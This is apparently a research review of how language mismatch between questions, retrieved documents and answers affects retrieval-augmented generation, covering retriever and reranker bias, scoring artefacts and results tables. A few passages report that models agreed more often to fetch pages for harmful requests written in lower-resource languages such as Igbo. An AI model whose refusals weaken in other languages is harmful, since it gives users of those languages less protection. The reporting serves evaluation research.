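# Grounding and Safety in Language Models When Context and Query Differ in Language

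## What a language mismatch is and how its effect is isolated

A language mismatch occurs when a question, the documents that should support the answer, and the answer itself are not all in one language. It matters most for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which many web-search assistants, company helpdesks and research agents use. A RAG system searches a collection of documents and gives the best matches to a language model along with the user's question. The model then answers from those documents instead of relying only on what it learned in training.

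Such systems often cross languages because some languages have far more documents than others. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025), in *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, searched Wikipedia for passages containing the answers to several thousand factual questions. For 88% of the questions in Khmer, they found such passages only in other languages, so a Khmer speaker would get either mismatched evidence or none. Documents in a second language also help speakers of well-documented languages. Liu, Trenous and colleagues (2025), in *XRAG*, ran real queries from users in Germany through Google and had a language model grade the results. German pages alone held enough information for 59.8% of the queries, while German and English pages together held enough for 71.5%.

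### One question, eight articles

XRAG is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which Liu and colleagues built from news articles. In one item, a user asks in German how much Walmart and ALDI together gave to the victims of Hurricane Helene in 2024. The model receives eight English articles. One reports that Walmart and its affiliates were raising their commitment to $10 million. In another, the American Red Cross thanks ALDI for a pledge of $1 million. The other six are distractors, which share the topic but do not contain the answer, such as articles about Walmart Canada passing $750 million in charitable giving or Aldi donating £2,000 to charities in Gloucestershire. The reference answer, written in German, is more than $11 million.

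A system can fail on this question in several ways that a single accuracy score may not distinguish. Its search engine may match the German wording poorly to English text and miss the Red Cross article. The model may have both articles but misread a rise *to* $10 million as a rise *by* $10 million. It may invent a sum, or add the Canadian figure and arrive at $751 million. It may give the right total but cite the Gloucestershire story for it. Or it may get everything right but reply in English, which the user did not ask for and perhaps cannot read.

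Grounding means basing an answer on the supplied text rather than on memory or invention. Faithfulness is how fully the supplied text supports the answer, and a hallucination is fluent content that the text does not support. Faithfulness differs from correctness. A correct answer about the Helene donations is not grounded if the model drew it from memory instead of the articles, and an answer that repeats a newspaper's error is faithful but wrong. Abstention means saying that the text does not contain the answer. Refusal means declining a request because it is harmful, which a grader can easily confuse with failing to carry out the request.

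Researchers also sort languages by resource level, meaning how much text is available for training. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) uses each language's size in mC4, a large public collection of web text, to class Chinese and Hindi as higher-resource and Swahili, Igbo, Haitian Creole and Lao as lower-resource. The label is a rough proxy, since the amount of each language in a model's training data is usually unknown. A lower resource level also doesn't always mean lower accuracy. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave models English questions and translated evidence, and one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, answered 94% correctly from Yoruba documents and 74% from Japanese ones. Each language had its own set of 69 questions, so some of that difference may come from the questions.

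### Three language roles

Three language codes describe any such case: those of the query, the context (the supplied documents), and the required response, in that order. The Helene question is (de, en, de). An English speaker's question about Japanese documents, to be answered in English, is (en, ja, en). *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Spanish-speaking employee who wants a Chinese summary of an English email thread, which is (es, en, zh).

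The notation shows how a "multilingual" result differs from a "mismatch" result. Most multilingual benchmarks compare (en, en, en) with (es, es, es) and (zh, zh, zh). A lower score in the Spanish or Chinese case means that the model is weaker in that language. It doesn't measure the effect of a mismatch, because none of these cases contains one. The field's terms can be confusing. Liu and colleagues, for example, use "monolingual retrieval" for the (de, en, de) case, which is monolingual only in the sense that all the articles are in English.

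The three letters also omit the language of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes, which is usually English. When Nawal and colleagues translated only the system prompt and the tool descriptions, the rate at which four commercial models agreed to fetch a page for a harmful request changed by 5.8 to 12.1 percentage points, depending on the language.

### Against which baseline?

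Suppose a system scores 55% on questions like the Helene one. Whether that is a loss, and from what baseline, depends on the case we compare it with.

The most common comparison is between the mismatched case and an all-English one, here (de, en, de) and (en, en, en). Liu and colleagues used it, and all five of their models scored lower on the German questions. This baseline is useful for measuring how much worse a model serves a German customer than an English-speaking one. But the mismatched case requires the model to read German, write German and connect German to English, so the gap in scores combines the effects of all three. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the model would have scored higher or lower if the articles had also been in German.

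That requires comparing (de, en, de) with (de, de, de), where everything is in the user's own language. *MLAIRE* (2026), an evaluation protocol for search systems, includes a test of this kind, which pairs an English passage with one of the same meaning in the language of the query. With the query-language passage, the model consistently answered more accurately and was much more likely to answer in the right language. The same-language condition is the relevant baseline for someone deciding whether to translate a document collection, but the comparison is also biased, in the opposite direction. If a model reads English better than German, the English passage has an advantage that offsets part of the mismatch's effect, so the measured gap is too small.

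Lu and colleagues ran both kinds of baseline on one dataset, and the effect of the mismatch has the opposite sign depending on which is used. The queries are in English, and the documents are English originals or translations into eleven other languages. They gave the models all the necessary evidence directly to rule out the effects of search.

| Prompt and question → documents | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
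|---|---|---|
| English → English | 90.4% | 94.7% |
| English → other language | 77.6% | 85.3% |
| Other language → other language | 71.7% | 79.9% |

Scores with the mismatch are 13 and 9 points lower than with everything in English, but 6 and 5 points higher than with everything in the other language. (About one question in twelve in the "other language" rows kept its English documents, which slightly dilutes the differences.) Lu and colleagues conclude that these models follow instructions better in English, and that removing the switch between languages does not make up for losing that advantage. The 13-point loss therefore can't be attributed entirely to the mismatch. Some of it comes from the difficulty of reading Yoruba or Korean at all, and these three rows cannot show how much.

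### Changing one role at a time

A more careful design changes the language of one role and keeps the other two fixed. Nawal and colleagues translated only the request, then only the retrieved page, then changed only the language of the answer. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) gives models the same pair of Wikipedia articles each time, one in English and one in another language, and varies the language of the question. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) translates every component of existing test sets (questions, answers, prompts, worked examples and passages) into four languages, so that the language of each can be set separately. Liu and colleagues switched the text to English step by step, first the question, then the supporting articles, then the distractors, and checked at which step the score recovered.

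This design shows which role's language causes an effect. It does not fully isolate mismatch, because replacing a German page with an English one changes both whether the page matches the question and which language the model must read. The result also holds only for the languages used in the other roles. English speakers with Arabic documents may get quite different results from Arabic speakers with English documents.

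To separate the two, a study has to cross the roles. Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, took laws that the United Arab Emirates publishes in both Arabic and English, kept each at random in one language only, and drew the language of each question independently. Answers had to follow the language of the question, so two letters are enough. If S(q, c) is accuracy for question language q and document language c, the average cost of mismatch is

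M = ½ [S(en, en) + S(ar, ar)] − ½ [S(en, ar) + S(ar, en)].

Arabic questions occur once in each bracket, and so do Arabic documents. Any added difficulty from either therefore cancels, provided that these effects are additive, leaving only the effect of the two languages differing. The widely used search model BGE-M3 scored 68, 67, 30 and 68%, in the order of the formula, so M is 67.5 − 49, or 18.5 percentage points.

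The average of 18.5 hides a large difference between the two directions. Scores for English queries fell 38 points when the answer was in an Arabic law, while scores for Arabic queries did not fall when the answer was in an English one. With a different search model, Multilingual-E5-Large, scores fell heavily in both directions, so the difference comes from the search model and not from Arabic.

Zhan and colleagues tested 20 models on all 27 ways of assigning English, Spanish and Chinese to the three roles, using short tasks such as finding the final meeting time in a message full of corrections. An answer counted as a success only if its meaning, language and format were all right. The success rate was 0.829 when all three roles used the same language, 0.746 when only the content differed (as in the Helene question), 0.694 when only the response differed, and 0.705 when all three languages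 were different. Within each group, every language fills each role equally often, so weak Chinese alone cannot explain the differences. Which role differs evidently matters more than how many languages are used.

The same data also give a multilingual result of 0.819 for responses in English and 0.706 for responses in Chinese. The gap mostly reflects how well models write Chinese when instructed to, so it is not a measure of the effect of a language mismatch. The tasks also involve no search, and the language rule was strict enough to fail a Chinese answer for containing "Room 327".

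### What else can produce a gap

Even a well-crossed design can go wrong in its materials or scoring. Weak search is the most obvious confounder, since a model cannot use an article that the search fails to retrieve. Researchers either supply the evidence directly, as Lu and colleagues did, or score each stage separately.

Most studies create a language mismatch by translating text, and the translation tends to be worst in the languages where the model is weakest. Lu and colleagues had experts rate the accuracy of 200 machine-translated documents per language on a five-point scale. Portuguese scored 4.89, Yoruba 4.12 and Zulu 4.10. These translations are usable, but translation errors could still explain part of a model's lower score on Zulu documents. Nawal and colleagues tested how much translation quality matters. On their full set, models were 27.5 points more likely to fetch a page for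 a harmful request in Igbo than in English. The difference was 23.3 points when they kept only the requests that independent checks had found to preserve the meaning and the harmful intent, so poor translation does not account for most of it. Translation errors can also affect the baseline. Liu and colleagues used Google Translate to make their English comparison for questions that draw on articles in two languages, and any mistakes there would make the gap look smaller than it is.

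If a model already knows the answer, it can misread every document and still score well. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues chose news from June to November 2024, later than their models' training data, and confirmed that the models answered only 6 to 15% of the English questions correctly without any articles. Models trained since then may well have seen those stories, so the check needs repeating for each new model. Subtracting the score without documents from the score with them does not reliably correct for memory. In the legal test of Amiraz and colleagues, the model got 27% right with no documents, but only about 10% on the questions for which the search had returned nothing useful. Their prompt told the model to use only the passages, which may have kept it from using what it knew, and those questions may also have been harder.

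Many tests use strict string matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it contains the reference answer word for word. This penalises mismatch in particular, because a model can copy the expected Spanish phrase from a Spanish passage but has to translate it from an English one. In an example from Qi and colleagues, the expected answer was "evolución de la lengua y la literatura alemanas". Given the English passage, the model produced "evolución del idioma y la literatura alemana", which means the same but scored zero. Chinese answers also failed because they rendered Aristotle's name differently from the reference.

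Aya-Expanse-8B scored 67% with passages in the language of the question and 32% with passages in other languages. When Qi and colleagues read 40 of the answers that had turned from right to wrong, most were acceptable paraphrases or transliterations. On a multiple-choice test, where the model only has to pick a letter, it scored 55.0% in both conditions. These results are good evidence that scoring by string matching and the need to write in the right language inflate the gap. They are weaker evidence that the mismatch doesn't affect reading, because even a helpful passage added only about eight points on the multiple-choice test, which leaves little room for a difference to show.

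**LLM judges are weaker outside English.** The usual remedy for the flaws of string matching is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a test of five judges across 25 languages, in which agreement averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) and was worse for lower-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a review of 33 papers, reports that researchers tend to trust such judges too readily and mostly rely on a single one.

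How much this matters depends on the judge's task. Amiraz and colleagues used their judge only to decide whether a short answer meant the same as a reference answer. Native speakers agreed with its verdict in 95% of English cases and 98% of Arabic ones, counting debatable cases as agreement. Grading how harmful a long answer is leaves more room for error. Nawal and colleagues' judge gave exactly the same score as a native speaker for 85% of English answers, 81% of Chinese ones and 78% of Hindi ones.

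Studies differ in how they score a correct answer in the wrong language. If a model answers the Helene question with the right total but in English, Liu and colleagues would mark it wrong because the user asked in German. Lu and colleagues instruct their judge to accept a correct answer in any language. Qi and colleagues count such answers separately, and Zhan and colleagues give one score for meaning and another for language. Accuracy figures from these studies are therefore not directly comparable, even when the models and languages are the same.

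## Finding evidence written in another language

A RAG system can answer only from the documents its search step finds, so a language mismatch can cause errors before the answering model reads anything. *Bridging Language Gaps* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025), a survey of search across languages, reports that researchers have typically treated the task as ordinary search with translation added. Most leading systems now compare texts in different languages directly, without translating them.

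### From question to ranked passages

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into short passages. For example, *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) cuts Wikipedia articles into passages of 100 words, or 100 characters for Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and puts the article's title in front of each passage. An embedding model then turns every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning (1,024 numbers in BGE-M3 and Multilingual-E5-Large). The model is trained to place texts with the same meaning close together, whatever their language.

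When a question comes in, the same model turns it into a vector. The system ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to the question's and keeps the nearest 20 or 50. A reranker, which is a slower model that reads the question and a passage together, then rescores these candidates. The best five or so go to the answering model. Below, "retriever" means the part of the system that produces the first ranking.

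A vector also reflects the language of a text, which can push the right passage down the ranking. Suppose the answer to an English question is in an Arabic passage. On meaning alone, that passage would score 0.80, another Arabic passage 0.60 and an irrelevant English passage 0.70, but sharing the question's language adds 0.15 to the English passage's score. The right passage still ranks first among the Arabic passages, but in the mixed list it ranks below the English one, which now scores 0.85. Real retrievers have no separate language bonus that an engineer could subtract, but the effect on the ranking is the same.

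The source of the bonus is less clear. *MLAIRE* suggests that it comes from training data. The developers of the E5 models paired questions with passages in the same language, while those of some newer models also used cross-language pairs. This is a hypothesis, since the models differ in many other ways. In older keyword methods such as BM25, the bonus clearly arises because they score a passage by the words it shares with the query.

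### Arabic and English laws in one collection

The crossed design of Amiraz and colleagues is well suited to measuring this. Their legal collection has 390 laws and about 1,600 questions. Their second collection uses the Emirati foreign ministry's travel pages and has about 2,000 questions.

Amiraz and colleagues scored each stage separately. On the legal questions, BGE-M3 put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 82% of questions. The reranker kept such a passage in the top five in 89% of those cases, and the answering model then got 79% right. With Multilingual-E5-Large as the retriever, the first figure dropped to 67% while the other two barely changed, and final accuracy fell from 60% to 50%. They therefore call retrieval a critical bottleneck. That description fits E5 better than BGE-M3, whose misses (18%) were no more frequent than the answering model's errors (21%).

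The losses are very uneven. Below, "found" is the share of legal questions for which the top 20 passages include the answer, and "correct" is final accuracy.

| Question → law | BGE-M3: found | BGE-M3: correct | E5: found | E5: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic → Arabic | 92% | 67% | 88% | 67% |
| English → English | 86% | 68% | 88% | 70% |
| Arabic → English | 89% | 68% | 51% | 38% |
| English → Arabic | 56% | 30% | 41% | 22% |

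BGE-M3's one-sided loss therefore already appears in the search stage, and similar asymmetries occur between other languages. *Hubness, Not Anisotropy, Drives Cross-Lingual Retrieval Asymmetry in Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026) tested five commercial-grade embedding models on 6,518 idioms and proverbs in English, Bangla, Hindi and Arabic. A phrase in one language often retrieved its translation when the reverse search failed. The paper attributes this to hubness, in which a few vectors are near neighbours of many others and crowd out better matches.

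Search accounts for only part of the loss on English questions about Arabic laws. When the law was in English, the system using BGE-M3 found passages for 86% of the English questions and correctly answered 68% of all the questions, a ratio of about 79%. When the law was in Arabic, the figures were 56% and 30%, a ratio of only 54%. At the higher ratio, it would have answered about 44% correctly, so roughly 14 of the 38 points were lost after the first ranking, possibly because of the reranker or the answering model. The travel questions show no such additional loss with BGE-M3.

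To find out why the retrievers failed, Amiraz and colleagues restricted the search to passages in the answer's language. A real system couldn't do this, because the answer's language isn't known in advance. With this restriction, the retrievers did almost equally well in all four combinations. An English question can therefore find the right Arabic law among Arabic laws, but it fails when English passages compete with them. Restricting the search also makes the task easier by halving the number of competing passages, but it does this for same-language questions too, so it can't explain why the gap between the combinations closed.

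Amiraz and colleagues therefore retrieve the 10 nearest passages in Arabic and the 10 nearest in English, instead of the 20 nearest overall, and the reranker then orders them. This raised the overall share of questions with a usable passage by about 3 to 5% for BGE-M3 and about 20% for E5, without a significant loss on same-language questions. The fix is simple for a collection split evenly between two languages, but with 13 languages, 20 places would allow only one or two passages each. They leave open how to handle more languages or an uneven split.

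The paper's two versions word the conclusion differently. In the introduction of the first, Amiraz and colleagues attribute the error mainly to the ranking of passages in a shared space, and explicitly not to the language mismatch between question and document. But when they outline their experiments in the same version, they call that mismatch the root cause. In the abstract of the version published in November 2025, they keep the ranking explanation, describe the drops as "substantial" rather than "significant", and add a second remedy, translating the query. The two diagnoses are compatible if the mismatch does harm here when passages in the question's own language compete for the same places, and little harm otherwise. Translating the query fits this account, since Arabic laws are no longer at a disadvantage once an English question is translated into Arabic.

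### Do retrievers prefer English?

A multilingual retrieval system may favour evidence in the language of the question, or favour English regardless of the question. For a Korean or Portuguese user, these biases conflict. Park and Lee (2025) found both in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*. A year later, they and two co-authors argued that the preference for English had mostly been an artefact.

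The measure in the 2025 paper asks how far a passage climbs the ranking once it is translated. The system retrieves passages for a question, translates those that are not in the question's language into a chosen target language, and ranks them again. For each question,

score = 100 × (sum of places gained) ÷ (sum of places that could have been gained).

Suppose a Korean question retrieves an English passage in third place and a Japanese one in fifth. Translating both into Korean moves them to first and fourth. They gain 2 + 1 = 3 places out of a possible 2 + 4 = 6, so the score is 50. Repeating this with other target languages shows which language improves a passage's rank most. Passages that drop in rank count as zero, so even a random reshuffle would produce a positive score. The score is therefore mainly useful for comparing languages.

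Park and Lee applied the measure to eight languages, using Wikipedia as the collection and questions from MKQA, a set of English questions that professionals translated into 25 languages. When the retriever BGE-M3 was given English questions, it scored 56 for English documents and 33 to 37 for documents in the other languages. With Portuguese questions, it scored 39 for Portuguese documents and 47 for English ones. Park and Lee concluded that retrievers favor both high-resource languages and the language of the query.

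Some of this depends on the translator. Park and Lee had used a fairly small translation model, then reran 100 questions with GPT-4o-mini, looking only at the top ten passages. For Korean questions, the score for Korean rose from 41 to 47 while the score for English stayed at 43, which put Korean ahead. They describe the rerun as consistent with their earlier results, which is true for French and Spanish questions, where English still led, but not for Korean ones.

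Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, raise the more basic objection that the answers to these questions are mostly in English Wikipedia. They put the share of answer-bearing passages at 73% for English and at most 1.4% each for Arabic, German, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Chinese. A retriever may therefore return English passages simply because they contain the answers. This imbalance would also explain why translating a question into English before searching works so well. For Korean questions, translation raised the share of questions with an answer-bearing passage in the top 50 from 16% to 25%.

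Their correction uses a regression to predict each rank-shift score from background factors. These include each language's share of the retrieved candidates, the size of its Wikipedia, the length of its passages, how often it contains the answer, and how many questions concern a region where people speak it. The corrected score is

corrected = observed − predicted + average of all observed scores.

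For Portuguese questions, the background factors predict a score 6.7 points above the average for English and 6.3 points below it for Portuguese. The correction therefore subtracts 6.7 points from English and adds 6.3 to Portuguese, which now scores higher than English. The figures below are averages over three embedding models.

| Language of question | Own language: observed → corrected | English: observed → corrected | Highest after correction |
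|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 39.8 → 46.1 | 47.2 → 40.6 | Portuguese |
| Korean | 42.2 → 43.4 | 44.4 → 37.7 | Japanese (43.6) |
| French | 43.7 → 40.1 | 47.8 → 41.2 | English |
| Spanish | 41.3 → 38.2 | 47.4 → 40.7 | English |

Park and colleagues conclude that the dominance of English largely disappears and that retrievers fundamentally favour documents in the query's language. Their numbers support the first claim better than the second. The question's own language scores highest for only four of the eight languages (English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese), and English still leads for French, Italian and Spanish. For Spanish questions, even Chinese and Japanese passages get higher corrected scores than Spanish ones, and it is hard to believe that a retriever actually prefers them.

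The method may be part of the problem. One background factor is how often each language appears among the top 50 candidates, which the retriever chose. If the retriever favours English, English will be common among them, and the regression will subtract that favouritism as if it were a property of the collection. The regression also contains a term for whether the two languages match, so it may remove some of the preference that Park and colleagues want to reveal.

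A cleaner test makes the evidence equally available in every language, so no correction for availability is needed. Amiraz and colleagues assigned languages at random and found no general bias towards English. With BGE-M3, Arabic questions found Arabic and English laws about equally well. *MLAIRE* compares translations of the same passage and records how often the version in the question's language scores highest. In a test with 12 languages, where chance would give about 8%, the figure was 99.9% for Multilingual-E5-Large, 64% for BGE-M3 and 24% for LaBSE, an older model. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest at finding the right content, it ranged from 53% for English questions to 98% for Romanian ones. A general bias towards English should produce the opposite pattern, with the highest figure for English questions.

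When a retriever returns passages in a language other than the query's, they tend to be in a related language, though the pattern varies. Romance-language questions often bring up Germanic passages, and one model, Jina-ColBERT-v2, tends to return East Asian passages for queries in many languages. So Park and colleagues are probably right that much of the apparent preference for English arises because the evidence is often in English. The preference for the query's language ranges from near-total to weak, and anyone building a system has to measure it for the model they intend to use.

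Translating a question into English gives access to more evidence but loses the original spelling of names and titles. Park and colleagues combined the English translation, the original question and alternative names into one long query. Across seven languages, this method found the right passage for 1,235 of 16,828 questions on which the English translation alone had missed it.

### What the reranker pushes down

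Wang and colleagues found that rerankers also have a language bias, so they may not correct a skewed first ranking even though they read the question and passage together. They used the MKQA questions in 13 languages, retrieved 50 passages for each from Wikipedia in all 13, and had a reranker choose five. With the widely used BGE reranker, well over half of the chosen passages were in English or the question's language (the paper gives both "around 60%" and "more than 70%").

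In one example, the question was who plays the blue lady in *The Fifth Element*. The reranker filled the first five places with passages that were in the question's language but did not contain the answer. The passage with the answer was in another language and ranked tenth, so the answering model never received it and made up a name.

To estimate how much such cases hurt answer quality, Wang and colleagues sorted the 50 candidates by language, took the best five in each, and had the model answer once from each group. They kept the answer closest to the reference. The score is the share of the reference answer's three-character sequences that appear in the model's answer.

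| Answering model | BGE reranker | Qwen3 reranker | Best language group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 48.9 | 47.1 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7 | 44.9 | 61.3 |

This gap of about 15 points is better treated as an upper limit on the harm from biased reranking, although Wang and colleagues attribute all of it to that bias. The last column reports the best of up to 13 attempts, chosen using the reference answer, and picking the best of that many attempts would raise the score even without any bias. Even English questions gain nine points with the Llama model, although the bias ought to hurt them least. A fairer comparison would split the candidates into the same number of random groups and keep the best answer from those.

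Their attempt to remove the bias also suggests that language accounts for a modest part of the gap. They had four models answer from individual passages, marked the passages that led to good answers, and retrained the rerankers to rank those first. For the BGE reranker, this more than halved the distance between the mix of languages it chose and the mix in the best-group condition, but answer scores rose by only one point. With the Qwen3 reranker, they rose by about two. Either the retraining improved the mix of languages without finding the right passages within each language, or most of the 15 points never came from language bias. Before retraining, both rerankers' scores had a correlation below 0.2 with answer quality, so they could misrank passages for many reasons besides language.

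The bias exists, but how much harm it does depends heavily on the collection. In the Arabic-English experiment, a similar reranker kept a useful passage 87 to 97% of the time when it received one, and was the most reliable of the three stages.

### When the user's own language is the better choice

*MLAIRE* argues that a preference for the question's language, so far treated as an error, is often what the user wants. Someone who asks in Thai can read a Thai source, check the answer against it and act on it, which may be impossible with an equally relevant German one. Studies of working search engines have found that users prefer results in the language of their query. The answering model may also do better with a passage in the question's language.

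Standard search scores count every translation of the right passage as equally good. *MLAIRE* instead gives a higher grade to the version in the question's language. It also sorts each top result into one of four classes, according to whether the content and the language are right, to show whether a system that favors the question's language also finds the right content. In a test covering 122 languages, BM25 chose the version in the question's language in 90% of comparisons between translations. However, its top result had both the right content and the right language only 50% of the time, and in 44% of cases it had the right language but the wrong content. A newer model, harrier-oss-v1-0.6b, chose the question's language in 82% of comparisons and got both right 61% of the time.

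Across the 33 retrievers in *MLAIRE*, those with better standard scores tended to have weaker language preferences. This trade-off comes partly from the scoring, which counts 12 translations as correct for each query. A retriever scores lower if it ranks other passages in the user's language above the remaining translations, even if its first result is perfect.

The disagreement with Amiraz and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the two tests cover different situations. In *MLAIRE*, the right passage always exists in the user's language. In the Arabic-English collection, each law exists in only one language, which may not be the user's. Multilingual-E5-Large has an almost perfect language preference in *MLAIRE*, and the same preference makes it miss about half of the cross-language answers in the Arabic-English collection. Real collections contain both kinds of document, so a retriever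 needs testing on both.

Preferring passages in the query's language works well only when the passages being compared all contain the answer. Moveworks, a company that sells workplace search, no longer uses English as an intermediate language for search. It now ranks documents in their original languages and puts relevant results in the query's language at the top. Whether this helps or harms users depends on how strictly the system tests for relevance before it considers language.

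## Reading evidence in one language and answering in another

Even when the model has the right passage, it may misread the foreign-language text, or understand it but fail to put the answer into the user's language. Translating the documents addresses the first problem, but the second calls for checking the answer or changing how the model generates it. To tell the two problems apart, researchers give the model the evidence directly, without a search step, and vary how much it has to write.

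### One passage and a short answer

Qi and colleagues tested this with four fairly small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) on three datasets that together cover 48 languages. For each question, the model received one passage containing the answer, in either the question's language or another. The instructions were in the question's language and specified which language to reply in.

Only one dataset, XQuAD, fully controls for passage content. Each of its 1,190 questions comes with a passage available in 12 languages, so the model gets the same information in both conditions. The passages for the other two datasets, MKQA and Global-MMLU, come from Wikipedia, so the foreign-language passage is a different text and may be more or less helpful. Qi and colleagues ran Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages, once as open questions and once with four options. The figures below are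 averages over the four models.

| Test | No passage | Passage in question's language | Passage in another language | Right, but in the passage's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | 9.6% | 66.6% | 31.9% | a further 10.2% |
| MKQA | 41.6% | 67.6% | 57.0% | a further 8.1% |
| Global-MMLU, open | 26.5% | 47.4% | 30.7% | a further 6.9% |
| Global-MMLU, four options | 49.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | does not apply |

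When the passage is in a different language from the question, accuracy falls by 35 points on XQuAD, 11 on MKQA and 17 on the open exam questions, but hardly at all on multiple-choice questions, where the model only picks a letter. Qi and colleagues conclude that the models understand foreign passages well but struggle to write in the required language. The multiple-choice test leaves little room for a difference, but a foreign passage still improved accuracy almost as much as one in the question's language, which is hard to explain if the models could not read it.

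The multiple-choice average hides differences between languages. On Sinhala questions, Gemma-2-9B scored 40.6% with Sinhala passages and 49.9% with foreign ones, probably because it reads Sinhala poorly. On Swahili questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.2% with Swahili passages and 32.8% with foreign ones. The average difference can therefore be zero even when accuracy falls for some users and rises for others.

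On XQuAD, accuracy depended more on the shared language of the question and answer than on the language of the passage. Thai passages helped Aya-Expanse-8B whatever the language of the question, even though the model doesn't officially support Thai. Qi and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how well models did and how many word fragments the two languages share. These results fit the explanation that models have trouble writing in the answer language, although a weak grasp of the question would produce a similar pattern.

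### How much of the gap comes from scoring

The 35-point gap on XQuAD considerably overstates misreading, because about 10 points of it are correct answers in the passage's language. These are still failures for a user who cannot read that language, but the model had found the answer.

Strict string matching probably explains most of the other 25 points. Qi and colleagues checked 40 of Aya's failures by hand, and most were acceptable answers in different words. If that holds generally, string matching is the largest component of the gap. But they give no exact count of these acceptable answers, and they checked only Aya's answers in Spanish and Chinese.

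The MKQA results support this reading. Its answers are mostly short, which leaves less room for paraphrase, and the gap shrinks to only two to three points when answers in the wrong language count as correct. But the models could answer 42% of the questions from memory, so they also depended less on the passage.

The share of answers in the wrong language varies greatly between models. Aya received English questions with non-English passages, along with instructions in English to answer in English. It gave the right answer in English for 23.6% of the questions and in the passage's language for another 49.9%. On the same task, Gemma gave the right answer in English for 61.5% and in the passage's language for only 5.0%.

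Qi and colleagues also used a tool called MIRAGE to test whether Aya's answers depended on the passages. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to each word with and without the passage, and marks a sentence as sensitive to the context if at least one word's probabilities shift enough. On samples of 500 questions each from XQuAD and MKQA, it marked 95 to 100% of the answers as sensitive, whether or not the passage was in the question's language. So passages in other languages do affect Aya's answers. The result is weaker evidence that Aya interprets them correctly, because a misinterpreted passage would also shift the probabilities.

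### Irrelevant passages do more harm than foreign ones

A real system usually supplies several passages, some of them useless. Qi and colleagues therefore gave the models one useful foreign-language passage and three distractors. This time they accepted correct answers in any language. On MKQA, the distractors lowered scores by 9 to 24 points, depending on the model.

The language of the distractors mattered much less. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 66.6% to 49.6% when they were in the question's language and to 53.8% when they were in other languages. That difference of about four points was the largest among the four models, and Llama-3.2-3B did slightly worse with distractors in other languages. MIRAGE showed a similarly small difference for Aya on 50 MKQA questions. When the three distractors were in the question's language, an average of 0.94 of them influenced the answer more than the useful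 passage did, compared with 0.86 when they were not. With so few questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Several passages in a foreign language can be more useful than a single passage in the question's language. On MKQA, accuracy was 4 to 10 points higher with three useful foreign-language passages than with one useful passage in the question's language.

### Combining two articles

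Most of the questions above can be answered with one fact from one passage. The XRAG questions from Liu and colleagues require the model to combine information from two news articles and ignore six others, as in the Helene example. GPT-4o drafted the questions from pairs of related articles, and professional annotators checked them.

In the first of two tests, all the articles are in English and 1,000 questions are in the user's language. The baseline uses the same questions in English. Three LLM judges vote on each answer, and an answer in the wrong language counts as an error.

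| Model | English | German | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.4% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.8% | 37.4% | 40.1% | 37.6% | 38.5% | 38.4% |
| Mistral Large | 43.3% | 36.5% | 39.5% | 30.6% | 18.9% | 31.4% |
| Command-R+ | 45.7% | 39.8% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 33.8% | 37.3% |
| Nova Pro | 54.0% | 44.8% | 49.3% | 37.3% | 34.3% | 41.4% |

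GPT-4o loses 6.9 points of accuracy on average, and Nova Pro loses 12.6. Some of this loss occurs because all five models sometimes replied in English. GPT-4o and Command-R+ did this least often, and Mistral Large did it most often. The accuracy figures count both wrong facts and replies in the wrong language as errors, so cases where a model misread the articles cannot be separated out.

Here too, distractors reduced accuracy more than the change of language did. Given only the two relevant articles, GPT-4o answered 75.4% of the English questions correctly, 13 points more than with the distractors added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 25 points to distractors and only about four to the change of language.

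The models all date from 2024, so the table is a poor guide to the accuracy of current systems. It may also overstate GPT-4o's accuracy, because GPT-4o wrote the questions and was one of the judges.

### Translating the task step by step

In the second test, the evidence is in two languages. One question asks in German whether the United States or Germany was first to win a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. A German article reports that Lukas Märtens won the 400-metre freestyle on 27 July. An English article reports that the first American gold came in the last swimming race of the same day. The model needs both articles to work out that the answer is Germany. It also receives three distractors in each language.

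Liu and colleagues then switched the task to English in stages. Each figure below is an average over German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic, with 300 questions per language.

| What is in English | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Large | Command-R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the articles | 57.6% | 44.0% | 37.7% | 37.2% |
| Also the question and answer | 58.3% | 44.4% | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| Also both relevant articles | 61.2% | 46.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
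| Everything | 61.6% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 44.8% |

Changing the question and answer to English raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.8 points. Translating the relevant articles added another 1.8 to 5.0. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is reasoning over information in different languages, not writing in a language other than English.

The first step is a good test of writing because it keeps the amount of foreign evidence the same. With a German question, the English article is foreign instead of the German one. So having to understand a German question and write a German answer did little by itself to hurt these models' performance.

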